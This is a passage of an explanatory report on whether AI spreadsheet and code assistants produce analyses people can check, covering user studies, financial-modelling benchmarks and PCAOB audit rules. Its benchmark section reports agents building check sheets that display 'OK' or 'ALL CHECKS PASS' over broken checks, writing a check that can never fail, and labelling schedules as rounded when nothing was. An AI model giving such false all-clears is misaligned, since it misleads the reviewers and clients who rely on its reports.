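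In a workbook, F2 and F3 do a similar job. Some of the advantage of cells in premise 4 therefore comes from visible intermediate results, which a Python program can also print. However, Gu and colleagues prepared extra tables by splitting up long chains of code, so an ordinary assistant may provide fewer tables. A few participants also distrusted the tables and charts because they didn't know how the tool had made them.

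### What programming experience changed

A software engineer in the study went straight to the code, and another participant compared the task to a code review. Several who didn't know Python could still follow the program because they knew another way of working with data, such as SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One planned the query in SQL and then compared it with the assistant's explanation and the comments in the code.

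Others could pick out key words but were not confident that they understood the program. Two of them preferred the written explanation. Another couldn't tell whether the code had divided the data correctly, so they didn't trust the intermediate tables and concentrated on the original one.

This suggests that understanding how to filter, group and join data matters at least as much as knowing a particular programming language. A person who doesn't understand those operations will struggle with both the formula in F3 and the Python.

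Understanding the procedure could also mislead people. One analyst used the explanation and code for the returned-products task to work out what the answer should look like. The result matched, so the analyst approved it, but both the expectation and the result were wrong. Analysts often noticed errors sooner when the assistant had stated its assumptions. In a task about hotel rankings, it wrote that it was "assuming" a column headed 2021 contained each hotel's rank that year, but this assumption was false.

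Gu and colleagues give no overall detection rate, but they list the steps in every check. In 11 of the 39 checks of a faulty analysis, they did not record the analyst noticing a problem. This is only a rough guide to how many errors people missed, because one of the 11 checks ended without a verdict and in others the analyst may have recognised the error at the final step. The analysts also had reasons to be alert, since the researchers had warned them of possible problems and put an error in the practice task.

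### Reviewing a spreadsheet agent step by step

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, tested whether people check an AI's work better if they follow it as it happens. They built PISTA, an Excel add-in that pauses after each important step. It explains the step, shows the formula and the data it uses, and lets the user ask questions or correct that step alone. If a correction affects later steps, PISTA creates a second version of the work so the user can compare the two.

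Sixteen people aged 21 to 31 took part. Twelve were graduate students and four worked in financial analytics. Each did one task with PISTA and another with a basic version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. The tasks each had five parts and included looking up prices, calculating revenue and removing duplicates. The researchers measured how many parts participants completed and how many problems were found. They also asked participants to explain what the agent had done and why, then counted the relevant points, such as a step, a formula or a reason for a change.

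| Average result | PISTA | Basic version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Relevant points in explanations | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Words per instruction to the agent | 12.9 | 27.6 |

Participants understood the work better with PISTA, and the difference in their explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.015). They could also correct the agent with shorter instructions, but they completed about the same share of the tasks. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for the number of problems detected, and that number includes some that the tool itself pointed out.

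They conclude that users caught errors they would have missed in a review at the end, but this relies on participants' own accounts. A stronger test would plant the same errors in both versions and count how many people found them in each.

Participants also trusted PISTA more. One said that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking its work. Sabouri and colleagues argue that this trust was well founded because people had seen each step. To establish that, they would have to show that trust fell when the agent was wrong, which they didn't measure. Since participants completed only about half of each task with either version, some of the extra trust may have been misplaced.

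The experiment can't show whether formulas are easier to check than Python, because both versions worked inside Excel. But it does indicate how people use formulas, since only six of the 16 participants used PISTA's display of the underlying calculation. In an earlier trial of a simpler tool, four of eight participants complained that the logic was hidden behind the values. They could have clicked on any cell to read its formula, but this was impractical across a large range. PISTA addressed this by displaying one formula and the range it filled, so if an assistant has copied a formula down 500 rows, the user has one formula to check instead of 500.

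### Agreeing on a plan first

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier point at which users can step in, before the agent changes the workbook. The researchers, all from Microsoft, tested a prototype of the planning feature that the company later added to Copilot in Excel. The agent asked questions and proposed a plan of up to seven steps, which users could edit. The comparison version started work immediately. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

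The 24 participants used spreadsheets regularly and knew what formulas were. In February 2026, each did one task with planning and one without. Half created a budget and a schedule, and the other half used large tables to choose a holiday and a film. The researchers recorded the conversations, compared the finished workbooks and gave participants a questionnaire.

The planning version moved much of the discussion to the start. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, and 14 percent of their requirements came after they saw changes to the workbook, compared with 41 percent without planning. They spent fewer turns refining the result (1.4 instead of 2.2), but the whole task took longer (10.4 minutes instead of 8.8). Most preferred planning for creating a workbook, but opinions were more mixed among those analysing data.

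The finished workbooks had similar contents. Twenty-two participants were very satisfied with the one they made with planning, and 23 with the one they made without it. People also didn't examine the plans very actively. Ten of the 24 changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly, although 14 said they liked being able to. Kumar and colleagues suggest that such controls are valuable even to people who don't use them, because having them makes people feel in control. But a user who feels in control may relax without having verified anything.

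The study did not measure whether planning helps people find mistakes, because the tasks had no single right answer and the researchers planted no errors. The format of the plans suggests that they could reveal a wrong choice about what to count, but not a mistake in the formula. A plan for the sales question might include "Count each customer with a paid account once." A manager who wanted to include trial customers could object before the agent started. But the researchers told the agent to leave low-level details out of its plans, so a user who approved that sentence would still have to check whether the formula in F3 counted customers or payments.

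### When checking is worth the effort

People often accept an AI system's wrong answer, which researchers call over-reliance. One explanation is that people are naturally inclined to trust machines or avoid mental effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it.

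In five experiments, 731 people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some also saw an explanation, which was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Solving a maze of that size is hard, but checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier. Explanations written as lists of directions ("left, up, right") took more effort to check and reduced over-reliance less. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned more for correct answers.

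The same reasoning applies to an analysis. Let *p* be the probability that a result is wrong, *q* the probability that a check would reveal the error, and *L* the loss that finding it would prevent. On average, the check saves

*p* × *q* × *L*

and is worth doing if it costs less than that. Suppose one result in ten is wrong, a check finds half of the errors, and an error costs $2,000. The check then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $100. For a reader who can't follow the code, *q* is close to zero, so reading it is a waste of time however high the stakes. If better models reduce the error rate to one in fifty, the same check saves only $20. People then have less reason to check, and the remaining errors are more likely to get through.

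Thorough checks also take disproportionately more effort than quick ones. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives *s* + *s*²/2 as an example of the effort needed for a check of depth *s*, where 0 is no check and 1 is the deepest possible. Going halfway takes 0.625 units of effort, and going the rest of the way takes another 0.875. The first errors are easy to see, but finding later ones may require recomputing the result or asking an expert.

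People's descriptions of their own habits broadly fit this account. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 percent of participants said they always verified information from a language model, 51 percent did so selectively and 11 percent never did. Many decided based on how serious a mistake would be for them, and those who didn't check mostly seemed to lack the necessary knowledge. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that 52.8 percent of scientists surveyed checked AI-written code by running it to see whether it worked. Only 19.4 percent mentioned reading it, and 7.5 percent compared the output with a known result. Running a program is the easiest of these checks, but a program that wrongly includes Baker also runs without an error and prints 500.

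The highlighted path in the mazes always matched the suggested exit, so a wrong suggestion came with a visible flaw. An assistant's summary in office work, however, can be false and still read well. Checking such a summary is easy but does not reveal the error.

### Who can check formulas, code or neither

Formulas help people who know spreadsheets and understand what the figures mean. An accountant who can't read Python can click on F2, see which rows it adds up, and edit Baker's amount to check whether F4 changes. Formulas help less if the calculation fills thousands of cells or if a single formula contains the whole calculation.

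Code helps people who program check an analysis, especially when the assistant has cleaned or combined a lot of data. They can, for example, read the single line that removes trial accounts and run the program on a small test file. An analyst who knows only SQL may get most of the same benefit with comments and intermediate tables.

A sales manager may be unable to read the code behind an analysis, yet know better than anyone what counts as a paying customer. The manager can check a plain definition, a list of the customers counted, or a total that should match last month's accounts. These checks would help with the planning errors that Aurigemma and Panko's inspectors often missed. A programmer who has never worked in sales can confirm that the code selects "paid", but not that "paid" is the right category.

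Premise 4 is therefore true of many office workers but not of everyone who checks an analysis. None of these experiments gave the same people the same analysis both as formulas and as Python, so there is no good estimate of the size of the difference.

The total time spent checking an analysis also grows with the number of readers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author organises an argument once, while every later reader has to reconstruct it. If ten colleagues each need 20 minutes to work out where the 500 came from, they spend 200 minutes in total. A definition and a small table that halved this would save 100 minutes, far more than they would take to add.

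### Asking a second AI to read the code

One objection to premise 4 is that users can ask another model to check the code instead of reading it themselves. Models can be good at this. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) tested 20 models on a spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. The best model found all 12, and several others found 9 to 11. These results are well above the 60 percent that Panko reports for people, though on a different spreadsheet. The models were better at spotting wrong references than at spotting odd-looking numbers or missing terms, such as fixed costs left out of a profit formula.

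AI reviewers also examine material that people skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several were impressed that the AI had examined the authors' code. One said that a human reviewer would not have opened it, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data was wrong. Another thought the AI's criticism seemed correct but could not be certain without reading all the code, so someone still had to check whether the problem was real.

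A second model misses many errors in harder material. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted errors in code and analyses written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had other models review them. The combined findings of several reviewers matched only 56.7 percent of the planted errors, and there were false alarms. Newer models may do better.

To check an analysis, a second reader needs the original question, including the definition of a paying customer, along with the code that actually ran, the data and preferably the intermediate results. Without the question, the reader can confirm only that the code runs as written. *Fail Loudly* (2026) found that errors persisted in a data-analysis agent even when it repeatedly verified its own work. A system that recorded each operation with its inputs and results, and checked them automatically, had fewer such errors and scored higher on three benchmarks.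 If the user pastes only "500" and the first assistant's summary into another chat, the second model has little more information than the user does.

The reader should also be independent, because a second copy of the same model may misread the question in the same way. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that before software counts a review as complete, it should confirm that the reviewer comes from a different provider, received all the material and gave a usable answer. The paper's own test system initially accepted a verdict from a reviewer program that had ended with an error.

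The second model's answer is also more useful if it is easy to check. A manager who can't program can check "The total includes row 4, which is a trial account" by looking at row 4, because the model has already done the harder work of finding that row.

A reviewer who says the code looks fine may have missed an error. Suppose one analysis in ten contains an error, and the reviewer catches 56.7 percent of errors and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 analyses, 100 are faulty, and the reviewer approves about 43 of them along with the 900 sound ones. About 4.6 percent of the approved analyses are therefore still wrong. The review roughly halves the risk, which may be enough for a weekly sales update but not for published accounts.

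## Whether assistants inside the spreadsheet produce work that is easier to check

The argument against fixed results assumes that assistants working in the workbook produce something easier to check, which its four premises don't establish.

### Microsoft's case for the grid

Sumit Chauhan, a corporate vice president in Microsoft's Office group, argued for having AI work in the workbook in *Excel as a Literate Computation Surface for AI* (2026). Chauhan wrote that AI systems usually deliver an answer apart from the computation behind it, as a summary, a script or a finished file. In Excel, the inputs, formulas and intermediate results are in the same grid. An agent that writes formulas there leaves a calculation that other people can run.

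Chauhan expects this to make reviews take less work. A reviewer who disagrees with a number can point to a single cell or assumption and edit the cell directly, without prompting the model again. The workbook also still runs months later without the conversation that produced it.

The evidence is an internal test in which Microsoft's agent updated a financial model of a listed company after its quarterly results came out. The agent took the exact figures from the official accounts, entered only the new quarter's results, and left the company's own forecasts unchanged. It didn't overwrite totals, margins or growth rates, so Excel recalculated them. A chat-based model given a comparable task relied on headline figures, confused the company's forecasts with results, replaced calculated cells with its own values and introduced formatting errors. Its workbook looked plausible, but Chauhan judged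 it "incomplete and not auditable".

This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it gives little detail. Chauhan doesn't name the chat model, say whether it could run code, or report how many attempts either system made. Two of the faults come from misreading the source documents, which an agent inside Excel could do just as easily. The fault most relevant to the argument is replacing calculated cells with fixed numbers, but agents outside Excel can write formulas too.

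### A test with 101 financial models

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, October 2026) followed with a much larger comparison. It introduced MBABench-2.0, a benchmark in which agents build complete financial models. The original MBABench, by Yen and colleagues, couldn't isolate the effect of working in Excel because it grouped add-ins such as ChatGPT for Excel with chat products.

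Finance experts wrote the 101 new tasks from scratch. Each agent received a workbook with instructions, assumptions, a list of questions and sometimes supporting data. It had to build the model and answer the questions on a dedicated sheet. Fifty of the tasks were Medium-Hard or Hard, and the experts estimated that the longest would take a modeller with at least three years' experience 33 hours.

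Poeltl and colleagues ran eight models in selected combinations with four kinds of harness, which made about 20 agents:

| Harness | Products | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| Excel add-in | Claude for Excel, ChatGPT for Excel | Edits the open workbook in the web version of Excel |
| Chat product | Claude Cowork, ChatGPT | Receives uploaded files and returns a workbook for download |
| Coding agent | Claude Code, Codex | Runs any code it likes in a container, with LibreOffice to recalculate formulas |
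| In-house | A program by the research team | Edits the file with 21 spreadsheet tools, and LibreOffice recalculates after every formula edit |

Only the add-ins work inside the spreadsheet application. All agents received a short set of house standards, like those a firm might give new staff: a source for each assumption, notes on formulas that aren't obvious, and names for a handful of key inputs. The agents did not see the grading criteria.

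### How a workbook passes

There are 129 criteria. Of these, 93 apply to every task and 36 only where they are relevant. One of the 36, for example, requires a single labelled date to drive the whole timeline, so that an analyst can postpone a planned deal by changing one cell. A workbook passes if it stays within these limits:

| Importance | Criteria | Violations allowed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
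| Ultra important | 12 | 1, but all answers must be correct | No assumptions typed into formulas; no visible error values |
| Highly important | 41 | 2 | Simple, stepwise formulas; no merged cells |
| Important | 52 | 3 | Notes on formulas that aren't obvious; numbers aligned right |
| Not absolutely crucial | 24 | 2 | Names for key inputs; a source for each assumption |

A workbook fails if any answer is wrong or missing, or if the agent typed in a number instead of a formula, even if the number is correct. Poeltl and colleagues reject typed numbers because nobody can verify whether the agent calculated them in the workbook or copied them from another program. In the sales example, `=F2/F3` would pass and 500 would fail. Agents may type an answer directly only if it is text, such as "Yes".

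Fixed rules grade the answers and 19 other criteria. An AI judge built on GPT-5.6 Sol grades the remaining 109, such as whether row labels are clear. To test the judge, experts graded 12 of the agents' workbooks, giving 1,152 verdicts for comparison. The judge matched 96.4 percent of them. It wrongly flagged 1.8 percent of the criteria that a workbook met and missed 11.1 percent of the violations.

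The permitted violations partly make up for false alarms. Suppose a workbook is perfect and the judge wrongly flags each criterion with a probability of 0.0182. The judge grades 11 of the ultra-important criteria, so the chance of at most one false alarm among them is

0.9818¹¹ + 11 × 0.0182 × 0.9818¹⁰ ≈ 0.984

The same calculation gives 0.974, 0.990 and 0.997 for the other three levels. The product of all four is 0.946, so a perfect workbook would pass about 95 percent of the time if the judge's mistakes are independent. A flawed workbook is more likely to pass than it should be, because the judge misses one real violation in nine. Poeltl and colleagues therefore treat the pass rates as upper bounds.

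They also had Claude Fable 5.1 regrade 303 workbooks from three agents. It scored them about 1.9 points lower out of 100 but ranked the agents in the same order. An OpenAI agent led an Anthropic one by 11.3 points with the OpenAI judge and 11.6 with the Anthropic judge, so there is no sign that either judge favoured its own maker's model.

### Pass rates and correct answers

The best agent passed 16 percent of the tasks, and it was a coding agent. These are the top three according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark page that also lists the leaders on MBABench-2.0:

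| Agent | Pass rate | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 15.8% | 16 of 101 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 7.9% | 8 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT | 7.9% | 8 of 101 |

No add-in passed more than eight tasks, and the three systems that did all worked outside Excel. But the add-ins never ran the leading model. ChatGPT for Excel used GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude for Excel used Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 provides a fairer comparison because it ran in both Claude Code and Claude for Excel. Poeltl and colleagues cite that pair as an example of how much the pass rate changes with the harness.

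With one attempt per task, the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 10 to 24 percent for 16 passes and 4 to 15 percent for eight, so luck may account for part of the gap between first and second place.

The pass rule can also turn a small difference in quality into a large difference in pass rate. A workbook can pass with two highly important violations but not with three. Poeltl and colleagues also scored each workbook by the weighted share of criteria it met. On that measure, GPT and Claude models did about as well in coding agents as in chat products, but GPT-6 Astra passed twice as many tasks in Codex as in ChatGPT.

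The companies' harnesses made much less difference to whether the numbers were right. The top agent got every answer right on 59 percent of the tasks rated Medium or harder, and on 45 percent of the Hard ones. Misread instructions or poor professional judgement caused 85 percent of the GPT and Claude agents' faulty attempts. Only 13 percent failed because the agent had built the model wrongly or delivered it broken.

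One agent, for instance, paid employees a full month's salary twice a month. Another used simple interest when the instructions called for the Canadian method of compounding. In the earlier experiments, human inspectors found such planning errors less often than mistakes in entering a formula. Live formulas are of limited help in catching planning errors, because an agent that has misread the salary schedule will still write a readable formula, but one that pays everyone double.

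### What the add-ins left out

The add-ins' workbooks were less auditable than those that the same models made in the makers' chat products. They often had no names for key inputs, no sources for assumptions and no notes explaining formulas. The most detailed evidence concerns the two Claude models:

| | In Claude Cowork | In Claude for Excel |
|---|---|---|
| Key inputs | Usually have names, such as `Tax_Rate` | Rarely have names |
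| Tests of results against outside figures | Common | Rare |
| Notes on complex formulas | More common | Often missing |
| Calculations | Fable 5.1 tends to copy whole blocks and nest formulas | Both models tend to build one compact calculation |

A name saves the reviewer a search. `=B5*(1-Tax_Rate)` explains itself, while `=B5*(1-Assumptions!$C$14)` sends the reader to another sheet to find out what C14 contains.

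The add-ins did better on the calculations themselves. In one valuation task, the discount rate and the company's value depended on each other. In Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Fable 5.1 copied the calculation into 30 and 41 rows, respectively, so that the numbers would settle step by step. In Claude for Excel, it used Excel's built-in iteration, which repeats the same formulas until the numbers settle. This leaves a reviewer far less to read. However, in some other workbooks with circular calculations, Claude for Excel didn't explain the loop or include a switch to turn it off, so a reviewer would have to work out whether it was deliberate.

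Poeltl and colleagues attribute most of these differences to the harness, because both Claude models changed in the same way when they were used in Excel. They don't identify which part of the harness is responsible. It could be the add-in's default settings or the way it handles attached instructions, neither of which has much to do with working inside the spreadsheet. They also describe only the most pronounced strengths and weaknesses of each agent.

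The missing names, sources and notes probably don't explain the add-ins' low pass rates. The benchmark ranks names and sources as "not absolutely crucial" and notes only as "important", so a workbook that lacked all three could still pass. Font colours count for more, because several highly important criteria test whether a workbook follows the modelling convention of blue for inputs, black for calculations and green for links to other sheets. All the add-in agents mixed up these colours, for example by colouring ordinary calculations green. This would mislead a reviewer who relied on the colours without clicking on the cells.

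### A right answer in 150,000 cells

Some weaknesses appeared wherever the agents worked. On one Hard task, Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork answered every question correctly, using nested `IF`, `SUMIFS` and `INDEX` formulas across about 150,000 cells. The answers are traceable because a reviewer can trace the precedents of any cell, but Poeltl and colleagues call such models "very hard to review".

A large workbook can still be readable, since a reviewer can read a copied formula once and use Excel's warnings about inconsistent formulas to look for exceptions. Nesting is a bigger problem because it removes the intermediate results. The benchmark's guideline is to split any formula that nests more than about three functions. A script may well be easier to read than a formula that breaks this rule, because it can give each step a line and a name.

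Agents also built far more than they needed. GPT-6 Astra in Codex filled a leasing workbook with about 122,000 formulas across 1,200 columns. GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT for Excel made a loan schedule with 5,200 periods, only 180 of which were in use.

Another task required the agents to forecast a company's income, balance sheet and cash flow for each of 3,653 days, value the company and answer 130 questions. None of the steps is difficult alone, but an early mistake carries through to every later day. If a cost averages $100 a day but falls only on weekdays, the model has to charge $140 each weekday (7 × 100 / 5). An agent that charges $100 records $500 a week instead of $700. Seven agents misread one question and gave the balance of the company's share capital, 933.6 million, instead of its cash-flow movement, 26.4 million. ChatGPT for Excel built the daily balance sheet incorrectly, so its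 cash figure was off by about 47 million.

Only Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork got all 130 answers right, but its workbook still failed. The agent had hardcoded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and the spreadsheet model broke when key inputs changed substantially. A manager could have relied on its answers to the original questions but would have had trouble using the workbook to answer new ones. Of the 14 agents outside the in-house harness, 11 hardcoded the timeline.

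An assistant's written statements in a workbook can be wrong, just like its summary in a chat. In one task, Claude for Excel labelled its schedules "rounded to $0.01", but none of the 12,483 formulas rounded anything, and the cells only displayed two decimals. A reviewer can at least discover this by opening one of the formulas.

### Flags that read "OK" over broken checks

Nearly every agent added a sheet of automatic checks, with one cell that reports whether any of them has failed. A reviewer short of time may look only at that cell. In dozens of workbooks from several agents, it could read "OK" while some of the checks were broken. Grok 4.6, running in Codex, wrote this version:

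`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")`

The formula counts the cells that contain the word "FAIL". Suppose an assistant adds a check to the sales workbook that paid revenue is no higher than total revenue:

`=IF(F2<=SUM(C2:C7),"PASS","FAIL")`

If F2 breaks and displays `#VALUE!`, the check displays `#VALUE!` as well. It doesn't display "FAIL", so the count is zero and the flag reads "OK". One remedy is to count the passes instead:

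`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"PASS")=ROWS(D7:D30),"OK","FAIL")`

This reads "OK" only if all 24 cells in the range contain "PASS".

Claude Opus 5 wrote unreliable checks inside and outside Excel. In Claude for Excel, one of its summaries read "ALL CHECKS PASS" while the debt calculation contained `#NAME?` errors. In Claude Cowork, 18 of its check formulas on one task returned `#VALUE!`. Poeltl and colleagues consider a false all-clear worse for a client than no feedback.

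A check can also run correctly but fail to detect errors. On one task, GPT-6 Astra in Codex set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. In the sales example, a similar check could ask whether revenue per customer lies between the smallest and largest customer totals. The correct calculation gives 500, which is between 300 and 600, but the faulty calculation that includes Baker also gives 500 and passes. A better check would compare the result with something the agent did not calculate, such as last month's accounts. Fable 5.1 often tested its results against outside figures in Claude Code and Claude Cowork, but such tests were rare in the add-ins.

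### Place of work and form of answer

MBABench-2.0 fails workbooks that have fixed values in their answer cells, so every workbook that passed had live formulas there, whether the agent worked in Excel or ran code elsewhere. The benchmark therefore compares where agents work, while the form of their answers stays nearly the same. It provides little evidence about how much harder a pasted value is to check than a formula, or how often assistants paste values when there is no penalty.

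Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3, running in Codex, often filled their summary sheets with typed figures or text that would not update. GPT-6 Astra, also in Codex, wrote summaries that would update, as did the add-ins and the chat products. This suggests that running code outside Excel doesn't force an agent to paste its results, though weaker models pasted more often. Even a good product may paste results on an awkward task, as Claude's web product did with the trading simulation in the original MBABench.

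The results count against the claim that an assistant's work is easier to check simply because it was done inside the spreadsheet. They don't refute Chauhan, because Poeltl and colleagues did not test Microsoft's own agent, and they asked agents to build new models, whereas Chauhan's example was an update to an existing one. An assistant that works in the open workbook could be better at leaving other people's formulas alone, but a test that starts without a model can't measure that.

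No one measured how easily people could check the workbooks, either. The criteria describe features that finance professionals believe make a model easier to review, and an AI judge decided whether each was present. No reviewers were timed as they searched the finished workbooks for planted errors. Poeltl and colleagues also chose not to report a human pass rate, arguing that it would depend on the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work first. The 16 percent figure therefore doesn't show that agents do worse than people, who might also lose marks for merged cells and font colours.

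The commercial products may have changed since the test. The add-ins and chat products have no visible version numbers, so Poeltl and colleagues dated each attempt and describe the results as snapshots. The study's funders include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products took the top places, which is a reason for caution about rankings between companies. The funding matters less for the comparison between add-ins and coding agents, since both companies sell both kinds of product and neither has an obvious interest in a best pass rate of 16 percent.

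### Work that bankers would send

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker et al., 2026) tested agents on 100 junior investment banking tasks, with advice from 502 current and former bankers. The tasks took people five hours on average. Agents had to produce Excel models, and often slides or memos. An AI grader applied about 150 criteria to each task, and auditability was one of six categories.

In the main test, all nine models ran in the same code-running harness, so the test can't show whether an add-in would have made the workbooks easier to check. The models are also older than those in MBABench-2.0. The best, GPT-5.4, passed 16 percent of the tasks. The top result in MBABench-2.0 is the same only by coincidence, because a pass here meant a score high enough that a banker would probably want no more than light edits.

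Lau and colleagues ran each task three times. Average scores varied by only one or two percentage points between runs, and the models ranked in the same order each time. GPT-5.4 passed all three attempts on 13 percent of the tasks, slightly below its average pass rate of 16 percent. If MBABench-2.0's scores are similarly stable, its single attempts are good enough to rank agents, but not to establish small differences in their pass rates.

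In both benchmarks, agents rarely finish this kind of work to a professional standard. Lau and colleagues asked bankers how close the deliverables were to being ready to send to a senior colleague, and the bankers rated none of them ready to send unchanged.

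## What auditors accept as evidence

Written rules govern how an auditor decides whether the numbers in a workbook can support a signed opinion on a company's accounts. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard AS 1105 covers the evidence an auditor gathers, and AS 1215 covers the records the auditor keeps.

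### Enough evidence of the right kind

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, audit evidence has to be sufficient and appropriate. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, and auditors need more where the risk of a serious error is higher. It is appropriate if it is relevant and reliable. Collecting more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. For example, if an auditor asks a chat assistant five times to explain a figure, all five explanations have the same weakness.

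The relevance of evidence depends partly on the direction of a test. An auditor who picks rows from the sales table and looks for the invoice behind each one can find a sale that never happened, but not a sale that is missing from the table. To find a missing sale, the auditor has to start from the invoices and look for each one in the table. Tracing a formula's precedents can't reveal a missing sale, because it leads only to data already in a spreadsheet.

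Evidence is generally more reliable when auditors obtain it directly, and a knowledgeable outsider is a better source than the company alone. A company's electronic records are more reliable if it has effective controls over them, such as limits on who can change a file. Questioning the company's staff is never enough by itself to support an important claim in the accounts. It would be odd to give an AI assistant's summary more weight than the word of the employee who requested it, even though the summary isn't a statement by a member of staff.

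Auditors can't simply take a human expert's word either. If a company hires an actuary to estimate its pension costs, the auditor should test the company data the actuary used and evaluate the main assumptions and methods.

### Figures that the company produced

Before using a company's figure to check its accounts, an auditor should test the figure's accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. Suppose a company tells its auditor that revenue per paying customer was 500 last year. The auditor multiplies this by the forty paying customers the company has now and compares the result, 20,000, with the revenue in this year's accounts. If the correct figure for last year was 600, the estimate should have been 24,000. Accounts that showed 20,000 would match the wrong estimate, and the auditor could overlook 4,000 of missing revenue.

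The auditor should also consider whether the figure is precise and detailed enough. The average of 500 does not show that Adams and Diaz paid 600 each and Chen paid 300. If most of this year's customers are small ones like Chen, the average is a poor basis for the estimate, even though it is accurate.

Auditors can save work by testing controls when a company repeats a calculation. If the company reuses one workbook or script every month, the auditor can test the calculation once and then check how the company controls changes to it. If an employee instead asks a chat assistant to do the calculation each month, the assistant may write a different program each time, as Cui and Alexander's experiment showed. The auditor could then have to test twelve calculations a year instead of one.

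### The amendments on technology-assisted analysis

The PCAOB has amended AS 1105 and a companion standard, AS 2301, to cover technology-assisted analysis, its term for using software tools to analyse electronic information. The PCAOB says the changes apply to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For a company whose fiscal year is the calendar year, the 2026 audit is the first under the new rules.

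The amendment that matters most for AI assistants concerns electronic information that a company received from outsiders and gave to its auditor, such as purchase orders. The auditor should find out where the information came from and what the company did to it, then test whether the company modified it or test the controls over its handling. An assistant that removes duplicates from a customer's order file, or reformats the dates, has modified the information. A saved script would list these changes, and an auditor who can get the original file from the customer can compare the two versions.

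Another change, listed in the Federal Register (2024), concerns procedures with more than one purpose. If an auditor runs a single program both to look for risky sales and to test the revenue total, finding the risky sales doesn't excuse the auditor from testing the total properly.

The board did not intend to discourage such tools. Williams, then its chair, said in *Chair Williams statement on adoption of amendments to clarify auditor responsibilities* that some auditors might have avoided technology-assisted analysis, even where it would have produced better evidence, because they were unsure whether the old standards allowed it.

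### Recalculation and reperformance

Recalculation means checking the arithmetic. In reperformance, the auditor independently repeats a procedure or control that the company's staff carried out.

If a sales manager is responsible for comparing every account type in the table with the customer's contract, the auditor can repeat the comparison for a sample of customers. This might reveal that Baker signed a paid contract before making the 500 payment, so the label "trial" is wrong. Recalculating the results would not uncover this error, because both the formulas and the Python program use the label without checking it.

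Replaying a script differs somewhat from reperformance. An auditor who reruns the company's program on the company's file confirms that the program produces 500, but repeats any mistake in it. Writing a new calculation from the definition of "paying customer" is a more independent check. AS 1105 doesn't specify whether rerunning a client's code counts as reperformance. Its definition of reperformance also refers only to work by company personnel, though an auditor would presumably treat an AI assistant's calculation as the company's own, since an employee asked for it.

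### The experienced auditor with no connection to the job

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* applies to the auditor's own files and doesn't oblige the company to keep anything. The files must contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the engagement to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions, and to determine who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. This test is already in force and stays the same in the amended version that takes effect on 15 December 2026. The PCAOB originally proposed adapting the test from the rules for US government audits.

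If an auditor has an assistant check the 500 and records only the words "recalculated, agrees", the file fails this test because nobody could tell what the assistant calculated or from which data. If doubts arise after the file is complete, the auditor can't resolve them with an oral explanation alone, because it can clarify written evidence but not replace it.

The standard lets auditors keep their documentation on paper, in electronic files or in other media, so a workbook and a script are equally acceptable in principle. But the PCAOB's definition of an experienced auditor requires knowledge of auditing, the company's industry and its accounting issues, but not an ability to program. An auditor who files a Python script would therefore be wise to add a plain description of each step.

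Auditors can sometimes record how they selected items instead of listing every item. If an auditor checks every 40th invoice starting with number 452, they only need to record the source, the starting point and the interval, because another auditor can reconstruct the selection from them. Similarly, a fixed seed lets others reproduce the random numbers in a simulation.

Auditors must keep their files for seven years, far longer than the sandboxes described earlier keep files. They have 14 days after releasing their report to assemble the final set. The PCAOB applied this deadline to smaller firms for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. After the deadline, auditors may add documents, with a date, a name and a reason, but may not remove any. They must also keep information that contradicts their conclusion on a significant matter. For example, if three runs of an analysis on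 such a matter give 500, 500 and 575, the auditor must keep the third.

### The same 500, delivered three ways

The three deliveries in this table all contain the correct figure, but they leave an auditor with very different amounts of work:

| What the company hands over | What an auditor can do with it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A pasted 500 and the assistant's chat summary | Question the employee, judge whether the described method makes sense, and ask for the sales table to work out the figure again | The data, the operations performed, and any sign of which version of the file the assistant read |
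| Live formulas in a workbook with the sales table | Read the formulas, trace them to the six rows, recalculate, and change an amount to see how the result responds | Any rows that someone removed earlier, and often who wrote the formulas and whether anyone has changed them since |
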